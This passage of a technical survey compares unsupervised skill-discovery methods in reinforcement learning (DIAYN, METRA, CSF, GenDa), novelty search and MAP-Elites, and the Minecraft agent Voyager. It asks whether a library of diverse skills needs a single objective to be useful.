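Suppose the space has two dimensions and the skill's direction is (1, 0). A step that changes the position by (0.8, 0.1) earns 0.8, standing still earns nothing, and reversing the step earns −0.8. The rewards over an episode add up to the distance from the first state to the last along the skill's direction, because the intermediate positions cancel. Raising and lowering a hand therefore earns nothing in total, while an agent that keeps moving in the skill's direction for 200 steps can earn up to 200.

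Since φ has few dimensions, they have to represent the differences between states that take longest to travel between. For the ant and for a humanoid seen through a camera, two dimensions came to represent the body's position on the floor. METRA was the first method of this kind to learn varied ways of moving around for the simulated Quadruped and Humanoid from images alone, although the researchers colored the floor so that the images showed where the body was.

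#### Mutual information with a missing term

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) that mutual information can still explain METRA's success. They show that METRA's way of learning φ closely approximates a contrastive objective, which raises the score (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z when z is the skill that produced the movement and lowers it for skills drawn at random. Together, these two parts form a lower bound on mutual information. METRA trains φ on an approximation of both parts but rewards the policy only for the first. Zheng and colleagues say the second part discourages exploration.

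Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), learns φ directly from the contrastive objective and keeps METRA's reward. It also predicts the total future change in φ as a list of numbers, which it uses to calculate the value of an action for any skill. When they restored the part of mutual information that this reward omits, so that the policy maximised mutual information alone, the ant failed to discover skills. This result supports Park and colleagues' criticism of plain mutual information, although the two groups interpret the theory differently. Both groups reward their policies for distance travelled in the same way.

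### Adding a controller

To test whether the skills were useful, all three groups trained a controller to choose among them. In the DIAYN experiments, the controller chose a new skill every 100 steps for the ant and every 10 for the half cheetah. It learned from the task reward, given when the ant reached each of five waypoints in order or when the cheetah jumped hurdles. It did better on both tasks than three algorithms that did not use skills.

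For METRA, Park and colleagues froze the skills and trained a controller to choose one every 25 or 50 steps. The controller received the state and the position of the goal or the next hurdle. The reward was 10 for reaching a randomly placed goal in three of the five tasks, and 1 for each jump in the hurdle task. METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on all five tasks among the skill-discovery methods tested. Zheng and colleagues used the same setup and found that CSF performed about as well as METRA, doing better when the ant had several goals to visit and worse when the Quadruped had one.

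Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) later compared both with a new method, GenDa, in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*. The controllers again learned to use frozen skills, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained for only 20,000 steps when the agent received exact measurements of its body and 40,000 when it received camera images. The table shows average success rates over four runs.

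| Body and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, usual start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Humanoid from images, usual start | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

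Some of these averages hide large differences between runs. CSF's 0.35 on the Humanoid, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.34.

METRA and CSF did reasonably well when the Humanoid or the Quadruped started from the place where it had learned its skills, but almost always failed when it started somewhere else. The policy received the body's absolute position as part of the state, and its behavior came to depend on that position, so the same skill label produced a different path when the starting point changed.

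The lack of start conditions is a serious problem for composition, because the second skill in a sequence has to start wherever the first one ended. The controller therefore has to learn by trial and error where each skill works.

GenDa hides such information from the policy by learning a description of the state that leaves out whatever φ already captures, which is mostly the body's location. It also relabels each stored path with the direction that the current φ assigns to it, because the meaning of a given direction changes as φ changes during training. A version of GenDa without the restricted description still covered many states during reward-free training but performed poorly when the Quadruped started at a random location, so covering many states is not enough to make a set of skills reusable.

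### How much a diverse library can cover

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) later asked, in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, what mutual information can guarantee even with perfect training. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later time counting for less. If there are three states, the shares are three numbers that add up to 1, so each policy can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points that policies can reach form a flat-sided shape with corners. When the reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so at least one of the best policies is always at a corner. Every corner is also best for some reward.

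Mutual information equals the average divergence between each skill's point and the average of all the skills' points. It is highest when the points lie as far from their average as possible, which puts them at corners.

Every skill is therefore optimal for some reward, although nobody gave it one. This is a stronger claim than the trivial fact that any behavior is optimal for a constant reward. But the reward can be different for each skill. If three skills each stay in a different room, every skill is optimal for a reward found only in its room. A single reward makes all three skills optimal only if it is equal in all three rooms, and then it gives the agent no reason to prefer any one of them. So the result supports the idea that a library can contain many narrow goals without a unifying objective.

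The other results limit how broad such a library can be. The number of distinct skills is at most the number of states, unless extra corners happen to be exactly as far from the average as the rest. In one example with three states, the best solution has only two skills. Adding more labels produces duplicate skills. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there could be more than a million corners but at most 10 skills. The library therefore lacks an optimal policy for many rewards, and an agent that simply picks its best skill will often do worse than it could.

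A controller that switches between skills can produce behavior that no single skill contains, but only if the skills include the necessary actions in the right states. Maximizing mutual information does not guarantee that they do. A diversity objective alone therefore doesn't produce broad competence, and the agent also has to compose skills or learn more once it has a task.

The last result is more favorable and concerns learning a new task. Suppose an agent starts from some distribution over states, ρ, and then receives an unknown reward. It moves to a new distribution, ρ*, and pays a cost for how far ρ* diverges from ρ. Its total loss is

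regret(ρ*) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)

where regret is the reward it misses compared with the best policy, and D is the divergence. The starting point with the smallest loss against the worst possible reward is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. The agent can produce this average by drawing one of the skills at random and running it.

The three rooms show why, if we ignore the time spent traveling between them. Three skills that each stay in a different room have a mutual information of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and on average they spend a third of the time in each room. If a large reward then appears in one room, going from that average to spending all the time there is a change of 1.58 bits, whichever room it is. For an agent that began with 80% of its time in the first room and 10% in each of the others, the change would be only 0.32 bits if the reward were in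 the first room but 3.32 bits if it were in either of the others, so its worst case is larger than with equal time in each room.

This gives a mathematical reason to learn diverse skills before knowing the task, but the model of adaptation is idealised, as Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine acknowledge. In the model, the agent moves directly from one distribution over states to another, without collecting data or working out which changes to its network would produce the new distribution. Under this result, the skills are the best preparation for a reward, but the agent still needs that reward to determine which distribution to move to.

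### More complicated bodies

The half cheetah has 6 joints, and much recent work is on getting the same results with bodies that have many more. The Dog in the GenDa experiments has 38 action dimensions and a state of 226 numbers. METRA and CSF learned almost nothing useful for it, while GenDa reached the goal 55% of the time from the usual start and 53% from a random one. GenDa also needed less experience. After 2 million steps of reward-free training, its Humanoid skills gave success rates of 73% from the usual start and 77% from a random one, compared with 83% and 68% after 10 million.

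Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, ran a harder test on a detailed model of the human body with 69 action dimensions and a state of 359 numbers. DIAYN and METRA both failed to produce meaningful behavior. With METRA, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and apparently at random. The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints. Even if each of the 69 action dimensions had only two settings, there would be about 6 × 10²⁰ combinations at every step, and very few would be part of a recognizable movement such as walking or punching.

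The environment can also make skills harder to learn. Zheng and colleagues tried CSF and METRA in a version of the game MiniHack where the agent finds its way through five rooms joined by corridors. The layout changed between episodes, and the agent could see only part of it. Neither method gave consistently stable results. Park, Oh and colleagues point out that rewarding distance favors large movements, which gets in the way of learning the small, precise ones that a robot needs for handling objects.

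### Why researchers add human guidance

Rho and colleagues responded to the failure on the human body by giving the agent 20 recorded human motions, including walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the agent starts practicing, a network learns to map all moments of a recording to one direction on a sphere, with a different direction for each recording. The agent then trains with DIAYN's reward. When its label is the direction of the running recording, the reward is highest in states that resemble running, so the policy learns to imitate the recording. Other directions lead it to learn variations. The recordings contained only one sidestepping motion, to the right, but the agent learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts.

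The controller earned reward for getting near a goal and, when the task specified a style, for choosing labels close to that style. When any style was allowed, all the methods tested eventually reached the goal almost every time. When the task was to move backwards, CALM, a rival method based on imitation, ended up running forwards. The agent with reference-grounded skills kept moving backwards even when the goal was in front of it, taking a long detour to get there.

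Rho and colleagues built on DIAYN because METRA's reward doesn't suit repetitive motion. If the state describes only the body's pose, a walking cycle ends in the same state it began in, so its total reward is zero. Adding the body's location to the state made location dominate φ, and the policy then neglected the motion itself.

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) were concerned that unguided discovery spends effort on useless skills and can teach hazardous ones, so their method, *COLLIE*, guides it with human ratings. A person labels a few short stretches of behavior as bad, neutral or good. The system estimates a weight between 0 and 2 for every other state, based on its distance in METRA's space from the nearest state with each label, and multiplies METRA's reward by that weight. A state at distance 1 from a good example, 2 from a neutral one and 3 from a bad one gets a weight of about 1.58.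 If the good and bad distances are swapped, the weight is about 0.42, so the same movement earns less than a third as much reward. Luan and colleagues report that the skills avoided hazards and did well on later tasks with few labels.

Other researchers have used language models or instruction videos to guide skill discovery, though Rho and colleagues consider that guidance too general for complicated bodies. Guidance had already proved useful in 2018, when Eysenbach and colleagues gave DIAYN's discriminator only the ant's center of mass. This led the ant to learn skills for changing its location, and it then did better at visiting the waypoints.

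Diversity always depends on some measure of difference, and that measure affects which skills the agent learns. If a discriminator takes every joint as input, the agent can score well just by twitching, while a reward for distance favors walking over handling a cup. These measures happen to produce many movements that people find useful in simple simulated bodies, but they often don't in complicated ones, so people supply a standard of usefulness through recordings or ratings.

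That standard affects which skills enter the library, which is one way an objective can influence learning. The 20 recordings don't specify a task, but whoever chose them had some idea of what a humanoid might need to do. COLLIE's labels can come closer to specifying one, since moving toward a goal is one of its examples of good behavior. Neither kind of guidance has to commit the agent to one overall goal, but both weaken the claim that its useful skills came from diversity alone.

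### Where the objectives are

An agent that learns without a task reward still has an objective. DIAYN trains all the skills in its library to maximize a single quantity, F. This objective unifies the training, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do with the skills afterwards, such as whether to pursue a goal in the north or one in the south.

The controller during this period is a random draw of labels, so it has no goal. Eysenbach and colleagues chose it partly so that neither the skills nor the controller would be directed at any one task. Their work is good evidence that an agent can learn varied skills under a controller with no goal.

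In the DIAYN, METRA, CSF and GenDa experiments that used a controller, the controller learned to choose among the skills from a task reward. The relocation argument fits these systems, because the goal was absent while the skills formed and appears in the controller when someone sets a task. But the goal covers only that task, and another controller with a different reward can use the same frozen skills.

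METRA also doesn't need a trained controller when the task is to reach a particular state g. From the current state s, it picks the skill whose direction points from φ(s) to φ(g). This formula is fixed and uses no task reward, but it still selects skills according to where they are expected to lead, since the choice depends on the user's goal.

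## Collecting skills by searching for novelty

DIAYN trains a fixed number of skills to differ from one another. Novelty search compares each new behavior with those it has already found, so the collection can keep growing without any target. Like other evolutionary algorithms, it keeps a population of candidates, copies those with the highest scores, makes small random changes to the copies and repeats. The score in such algorithms usually measures progress toward a goal, but *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) scores candidates only on their novelty.

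The designer first chooses a behavior descriptor, a list of numbers that summarizes what a candidate did. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where each robot ended up. The novelty of a candidate x is the average distance between its descriptor and those of its k nearest neighbors, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The neighbors come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates. A candidate joins the archive if its novelty is above a threshold. Suppose k is 3 and a robot stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 2. Another robot gets through a gap in the wall and stops 10, 12 and 14 units from its nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 12 and it is more likely to have descendants. Once several descendants have stopped in the same area, stopping there no longer gives a high score. The archive keeps the population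 from drifting back to places it has already visited.

The easy ways to be different eventually run out. At first, a two-legged robot can earn a high score by falling over in a new way, but after enough kinds of falls, it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on problems where progress toward the goal is misleading. Their everyday example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, they must first push their fingers together. In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, some dead ends lie close to the goal. A robot that stops in one scores well for closeness, but its descendants would have to move away from the goal before reaching it.

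A small neural network steered each robot. The conditions used the same algorithm and settings and differed only in the score. In novelty search, the program used the goal only to decide when to stop, by checking whether a robot had reached it. Each condition had 40 runs of up to 250,000 robots.

| Basis of the score | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
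| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random numbers | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its best robots traveled 4.04 meters on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 meters when robots were scored on distance traveled.

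Novelty search can find things that a direct search misses, but it is an unreliable way to find any particular one. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compared novelty search with other methods on 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved the most, but no method reliably solved many of the mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps. In the most deceptive maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs, while searching directly for the goal succeeded in none.

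Solving a maze doesn't prove that a robot has a reusable skill, since it might have memorized one route. In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune took 50 robots that had solved the hard maze under novelty search and put them in a larger, unfamiliar one. These robots explored more of it than robots with random networks, even when the random networks had as many neurons. Velez and Clune then evolved robots to reach a goal at each of 14 places in turn. For 10 of the 14, evolution was significantly faster when it started from the experienced robots than from random ones.

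Robots that had evolved to reach the goal of the first maze explored the new one about as well, although it took 306 runs to produce 50 of them. The two kinds of selection led to similar abilities, which is another reason not to infer a system's objective from what it can do.

Lehman and Stanley's second paper also describes Picbreeder, a website whose collection of pictures grew out of people's choices. Users pick pictures they like, the program produces variations, and anyone can continue from a published picture. People have found pictures of cars, butterflies and faces this way, usually descended from pictures that looked like something else. When researchers set finished pictures as targets, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again. Users had followed their own tastes, without a single objective uniting their choices.

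### A grid of the best behaviors

Novelty search doesn't measure how well a behavior is performed, so a clumsy walk can score as highly as a graceful one. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to use the collected skills. Quality-diversity methods keep the variety but add a measure of performance. For example, MAP-Elites divides the space of behavior descriptors into a grid and stores the best candidate found so far in each cell.

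In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They described each gait by the proportion of time that each leg touched the ground, rounded to one of five values, which divides the possible gaits into 15,625 (5⁶) cells. Performance was the distance the robot covered in five seconds. The algorithm started with 400 random gaits in a simulator. It then repeatedly picked a stored gait at random, altered some of its 36 settings and simulated the result. It stored the new gait if the matching cell was empty or held a slower gait.

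After 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks on one computer, the grid held about 13,000 gaits. Many were slow, but they remained because each gait competed only with others in its own cell. A gait that hardly uses the middle left leg is useful mainly if that leg breaks.

Cully and colleagues then tested the real robot 40 times in each of six conditions and compared the gait it found with a standard hand-designed one. The speeds are medians, in meters per second.

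| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait from the grid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to a leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to find its new gait, without diagnosing the damage. In 90% of tests, it took between 24 and 134 seconds.

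#### How the robot chose a gait

The robot recovered by searching for speed. Its controller kept a predicted speed μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every gait x in the grid, and tried the gait with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ was only 0.05, so predicted speed mattered most. After each trial, the controller corrected its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. Suppose the gait it expects to be fastest, at 0.32 meters per second, barely moves the damaged robot. The prediction for a similar gait might fall from 0.30 to 0.12, while a very different gait still has a prediction of 0.27, so the controller tries that one next. It stopped when a gait reached 90% of the best speed it still expected from any of them.

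This controller is goal-directed, since it chooses gaits by their expected speed. Speed also determined which gait occupied each cell, so the library and the controller shared an objective. The library was still essential. The same kind of search found no working gait when applied directly to the 36 settings, without the grid.

A second experiment separated the two objectives. Cully and colleagues built a grid of more than 11,000 postures for an arm with eight joints, organized by where the gripper ended up. In each cell, they kept the posture that spread the bending most evenly over the joints, a standard unrelated to any target. To drop a ball into a bin, the controller ignored this standard and searched for the posture that would bring the gripper closest to the bin, so the same library could work for a bin anywhere within reach. The arm got within 5 centimeters of the bin's center in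 every run for 12 of 14 kinds of damage, and in 60% and 80% of runs for the other two.

### Is novelty an objective?

Describing novelty search as having no objective may seem odd, because it selects the candidates with the highest novelty scores. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) defines the method's goal as maximizing that score. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, makes a more specific objection, that the search has two objectives at the level of the archive rather than the individual candidates. One is to cover the space, so that every possible point has an archived point nearby, and the other is to do so efficiently, without crowding archived points together.

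Wiegand ran a simplified novelty search on lists of five unbounded numbers. In every version with a separate population, the archive stopped expanding within 500 generations, though it kept filling gaps between existing points. This contradicts the claim that novelty search must keep diverging. But the populations had only 2 to 16 parents, and the search measured distance between the lists themselves rather than between behaviors, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary novelty search stalls.

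Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective, in their field, describes where the search should go. Rewarding novelty doesn't direct the search toward any particular place. A behavior's novelty depends on what the search has already found, so a behavior that scores highly now may score almost nothing later.

The two sides are describing different things. Each behavior entered the archive because of its novelty score, so novelty is a unifying objective for the process of collecting. But the score doesn't specify a behavior or a state of the world to bring about. The process also isn't goal-directed in the sense used here, because it doesn't predict which change to a robot will produce new behavior. It makes random changes and keeps the ones that do. The robots themselves don't calculate novelty.

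#### Who decides what counts as different

The reply is weaker than it looks, because someone has to choose the behavior descriptor. Lehman and Stanley described their robots by ending position because the task in the maze was to reach a certain place. If they had counted turns instead, a robot spinning at the start could have been highly novel, while one that reached the goal might have looked ordinary. The descriptor therefore reflected a judgment about which differences were relevant, even though it left out the goal's location.

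In their own tests, describing each robot only by its distance from the goal made robots in quite different places look the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Removing two outer walls let robots count as novel by wandering off into empty space, and success fell to 5 runs in 100, compared with 2 for search aimed at the goal. Recording the position 200 times along the way worked about as well as recording it once, so a long descriptor did no harm by itself. But *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can do badly when the descriptor includes features unrelated to the task.

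*Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that how much diversity novelty search achieves depends on the beliefs of the person using it. The six-legged robot was less sensitive to the choice of descriptors, and recovered from damage about as well when Cully and colleagues drew six at random from a list of 63. But they traced the robot arm's two difficult cases to the descriptor they had used, because the grid did not contain the postures that would have worked after the damage.

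A descriptor still doesn't give the collection an objective. It determines which differences count but doesn't rank the results. A robot in a far corner scores as well as one at the goal if both are equally far from earlier robots. To favor the robot at the goal, someone must add another criterion, as Cully and colleagues did when they told the arm where the bin was.

### Archives with a language model as judge

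Some recent systems use language models to decide what is new. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, which grows an archive of language models alongside an archive of tasks. It creates each new model by blending the weights of two existing ones and adding random changes. Each model's behavior descriptor is a list of ones and zeros that records which tasks it can solve. AC/DC always keeps the model that solves the most tasks, and selects the others by how much their lists differ from those of the models that outperform them.

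A large language model also rewrites existing tasks to make them harder, easier or otherwise different, depending on how many of the models can solve them. A judge model then compares each proposed task with the three most similar tasks on record and decides whether it is new enough. The system also removes tasks that no model can solve and models that write gibberish. The descriptor changes with the tasks, so nobody has to fix it in advance, but people wrote the first tasks and decided what the judge model should do.

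Dai and colleagues tested the resulting models on standard benchmarks they had not used for selection. They measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Across four model families, groups of eight averaged 10.19% better coverage than a single larger model answering once. Eight attempts have an obvious advantage over one, and the gain was 2.04% over an ordinary model that also answered eight times.

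The better coverage of a more varied collection is also of limited use if the controller can't tell which member to rely on. With models from the Qwen2 family, the group of eight had 8.83% better coverage than the larger model, but it did 2.19% worse when a procedure had to choose one answer.

Other archives have simpler entry tests. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. A new version enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code, because otherwise it couldn't produce further versions. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), agents share skills as code and are instructed to keep a function only if it works with different inputs and doesn't depend on one state of the world. To pass either test, an addition must be reusable, but it doesn't have to serve an overall goal.

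### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can also decide for itself what to practice, and researchers call such agents autotelic. *MAGELLAN* (2025) reviews three common ways to choose goals, which favor those of intermediate difficulty, those that are novel or uncertain, or those on which the agent is making the most learning progress. An agent that follows learning progress would practice a task where its success rate has just risen from 20% to 40%, and leave one where it has been stuck at 95%. It would also stop pursuing random noise, which is always new but never gets easier to control.

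While practicing, such an agent can be fully goal-directed. Its goal changes from one attempt to the next, but the rule for choosing goals stays the same. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that in these systems an engineered signal, such as novelty or learning progress, or an engineered generator of problems still defines what counts as development. Like the novelty score and DIAYN's objective, this signal provides a unifying objective only for the learning.

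Designers can tell language-model agents in words to seek novelty. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) explores because its standing instructions encourage it to be curious. In Voyager, a Minecraft agent, a language model proposes the tasks, and Voyager's designers compare this curriculum to novelty search.

*GenericAgent* (2026) gives a more explicit rule. Every six minutes, a timer prompts the agent to consult its procedure for exploring, and if it has no tasks waiting, it plans some. It scores possible tasks on four criteria: breadth, which favors categories with few skills; depth, which favors improving skills it uses often; innovation, which favors new techniques; and utility, which estimates practical value. The agent can work out breadth and depth by counting the skills in its library and how often it has used each one. Estimating practical value requires some idea of what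 the skills are for, even if nobody has yet asked the agent to use them.

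## Voyager: a Minecraft agent that stores its skills as code

In Minecraft, players gather materials, make tools and explore a landscape that the game generates for each new world. The game has no fixed story or required goal. Progress still builds on itself, because a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, connected Minecraft to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released that year, and had the model collect skills as JavaScript programs. They did not train or adjust GPT-4, so everything Voyager learned was in its stored programs and its record of which tasks had succeeded or failed. Anyone can read those programs, which makes the library much easier to inspect than skills inside a neural network.

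### The loop

Voyager uses separate calls to GPT-4 for proposing a task, writing a program and checking the result.

The call that proposes tasks receives a description of the agent's situation, including its inventory, the blocks and creatures nearby, and the tasks it has already completed or failed. It returns one short task, such as mining three logs. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, adds background by generating questions and answers about the game. Wang and colleagues add this information to the prompt gradually to keep early tasks simple. For example, the agent's health and hunger appear only after it has completed 15 tasks.

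The system then searches the library. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for doing the task. The system turns the suggestion and any feedback from the game into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. In a test of 309 retrievals, the right skill was among the five 96.5% of the time and came first 80.2% of the time.

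GPT-4 receives these five programs as input when it writes a new one. It can also use functions that mine a given number of blocks, craft an item, attack a creature or explore until some condition is met. Wang and colleagues wrote these functions on top of Mineflayer, a code library for controlling Minecraft characters.

When the program runs, the game reports problems such as missing materials, and the JavaScript interpreter reports errors in the code. Another GPT-4 call, the critic, compares the task with the agent's final state and decides whether the program succeeded. If it failed, the critic suggests what to do next, and GPT-4 revises the program using all of this feedback. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager records the task as failed and moves on, though it may retry it later. If the program succeeds, GPT-3.5 describes it in a few sentences, and Voyager stores the program under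 the embedding of that description.

### From a stone shovel to a larger program

In an example from Wang and colleagues, Voyager tries to craft a stone shovel, and the game reports that it needs two more planks to make sticks and two more sticks to make the shovel. GPT-4 revises the program to count the sticks, check the planks if there are too few sticks, and cut an acacia log if there are too few planks. The program then makes the planks, sticks and shovel in that order. Once the critic finds a stone shovel in the inventory, Voyager adds the program to its library. Voyager made a stone shovel in all three of its exploration runs.

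If a later task involves digging, the shovel program may be among the five the system retrieves, and GPT-4 can call it from inside a new program. Several of the stored programs that Wang and colleagues print work this way. A fishing program calls another program to make a rod if the agent doesn't have one, and an iron-smelting program does the same for a furnace. Their example program for mining cobblestone first checks for a wooden pickaxe and, if there is none, calls the program that crafts one. It then explores until it finds stone and mines eight blocks.

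These checks address a problem with METRA's skills, which often failed when they started somewhere unfamiliar. GPT-4 is instructed to assume little about the inventory and to have its programs collect whatever is missing. A program written this way can start in many different situations, so it is easier to use as a step in a longer program.

The critic judges only one run, however, so an unreliable program can pass. The stored program for making planks works only if the agent already has a log. If the agent has none, the program tries to mine one, but it then uses its earlier inventory check, which found no logs, so it can't determine which kind of planks to make. Other programs are narrower than they need to be. One catches exactly five fish, although GPT-4 had instructions to write general, reusable functions.

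### The results in 2023

Wang and colleagues ran each method three times, for up to 160 prompting iterations, where an iteration is one round of writing or revising a program. Voyager found 63, 58 and 67 distinct items, an average of 63. AutoGPT, a program that breaks a goal into subgoals and works through them, found 11, 22 and 25. Voyager's reported 3.3-fold advantage is over AutoGPT. Two other methods, ReAct and Reflexion, never found more than five items in a run. Wang and colleagues had to adapt the three comparison methods from work on text tasks because no ready-made Minecraft agent based on a language model existed.

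The rival agents all had the same instruction, to explore the world and get as many items as possible. Having this one broad objective throughout did not make them broadly competent.

The next table shows the average number of iterations before an agent made its first tool of each level, with the number of successful runs in brackets. ReAct and Reflexion made none of these tools.

| First tool | AutoGPT | Voyager without its library | Voyager |
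|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wooden | 92 (3 of 3) | 7 (3 of 3) | 6 (3 of 3) |
| Stone | 94 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) |
| Iron | 135 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) |
| Diamond | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 102 (1 of 3) |

Voyager's best-known speed advantage, 15.3 times, is for making wooden tools, which took AutoGPT an average of 92 iterations (with a standard deviation of 72) and Voyager 6. Voyager needed only 7 without its skill library, so stored skills explain almost none of that advantage. They may have helped more with iron tools, which took an average of 29 iterations without the library and 21 with it.

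In a second test, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not seen. GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT. Each trial could last up to 50 iterations. The table gives the number of successes out of three trials, then the average number of iterations in the successful trials.

| Task | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | Voyager without its library | Voyager |
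|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diamond pickaxe | 0 | 1 (39) | 2 (36) | 3 (19) |
| Golden sword | 0 | 1 (30) | 3 (30) | 3 (18) |
| Lava bucket | 0 | 0 | 3 (27) | 3 (21) |
| Compass | 0 | 2 (30) | 3 (26) | 3 (18) |

Each cell has only three trials, so a single run can change a success rate by a third, but the pattern across the four tasks is still fairly clear. Voyager succeeded in all 12 trials with its library and in 11 without it, but the library made it faster on every task, by 6 to 17 iterations.

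### Which parts mattered

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Voyager during exploration. The agent obtained 93% fewer items when the system drew its tasks at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained in other runs. This random curriculum could require a diamond sword before the agent had any wood. The drop shows that the order of tasks matters, but almost any sensible order would beat a random one. Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed list of ten tasks leading to a diamond, which did worse than GPT-4's proposals. That comparison is hard to interpret because the list was designed to reach one item, while the score counted many. A fixed list as varied as Voyager's own tasks would have been a better test of whether GPT-4 needed to choose the tasks.

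Without the critic, the number of items the agent found fell by 73%. In this version, GPT-4 wrote and revised a program for four rounds on every task, even if an earlier round had succeeded. Some of the loss may therefore have come from wasted rounds, as well as from moving on after failures. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, even though GPT-4 proposed the tasks and checked the results in both conditions.

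Removing the library caused Voyager's progress to level off in the later stages of exploration, as one would expect if advanced tasks depended on earlier skills. Without its library, Voyager made no diamond tools in three exploration runs of 160 iterations. But in the tests on unseen tasks, still without the library, it made a diamond pickaxe in two of three trials of at most 50 iterations when asked for one. It may therefore have struggled during exploration partly because it was pursuing other things.

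AutoGPT's results also suggest that the library was less important than the critic. With Voyager's library, AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12 trials, compared with 11 for Voyager without a library. GPT-4 provided the subgoals in both cases, and the main remaining difference was how each system decided a subgoal was complete. AutoGPT moved on once a program ran without an error, even if it had achieved nothing, while Voyager moved on only after the critic judged the subgoal complete. The systems also differed in smaller ways, including how they replanned, so the critic may not account for the entire gap.

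### Voyager's objectives

The prompt for proposing tasks gives GPT-4 an "ultimate goal" of finding and doing as wide a variety of things as possible and becoming the world's best Minecraft player. Wang and colleagues compare this to novelty search, but GPT-4 has to predict which task will lead to something new instead of measuring novelty afterwards. It also has to choose tasks that suit the agent's circumstances. For example, an agent in a desert should learn to collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. Choosing tasks this way is goal-directed, and the stated goal is a unifying objective throughout exploration.

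Other rules in the prompt make this objective more specific. The next task should not be too hard, and the agent should look for rare materials and better equipment. It should not build a shelter, even at night, because it should keep exploring. The prompt also rules out building, planting and trading tasks, since Voyager could not see the screen and the critic would have trouble checking them. When people took over the critic's job or broke a building project into steps, Voyager built a house and a portal to another part of the game. The critic's limits had therefore kept some achievable skills out of the library.

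Each program has a much smaller objective. It is added to the library if it completes its own task, whether or not it makes the agent a better player overall. In one example from the critic's instructions, the task is to kill a zombie, and the evidence of success is rotten flesh in the inventory. The critic is shown the inventory only after the attempt, so flesh from an earlier fight could lead to the same verdict.

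The retrieval step matches texts by similarity, without pursuing a goal or predicting what a program will do. GPT-4 then decides whether to use any of the five retrieved programs for the current task, so most of the controller's goal-directed work happens while it writes code.

Voyager had collected its skills under one broad objective. In the new world, the researchers replaced that objective with their own tasks, and the library still made the agent faster, so Voyager could use the skills without the original objective. The controller continued to pursue whatever task it had, as the relocation argument would predict.

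### How much credit the skills deserve

The evidence that Voyager's breadth comes from its skills is that it got results faster in the new world, its progress levelled off without the library, and some of its programs call others. Wang and colleagues conclude that composing simpler programs rapidly increases what the agent can do.

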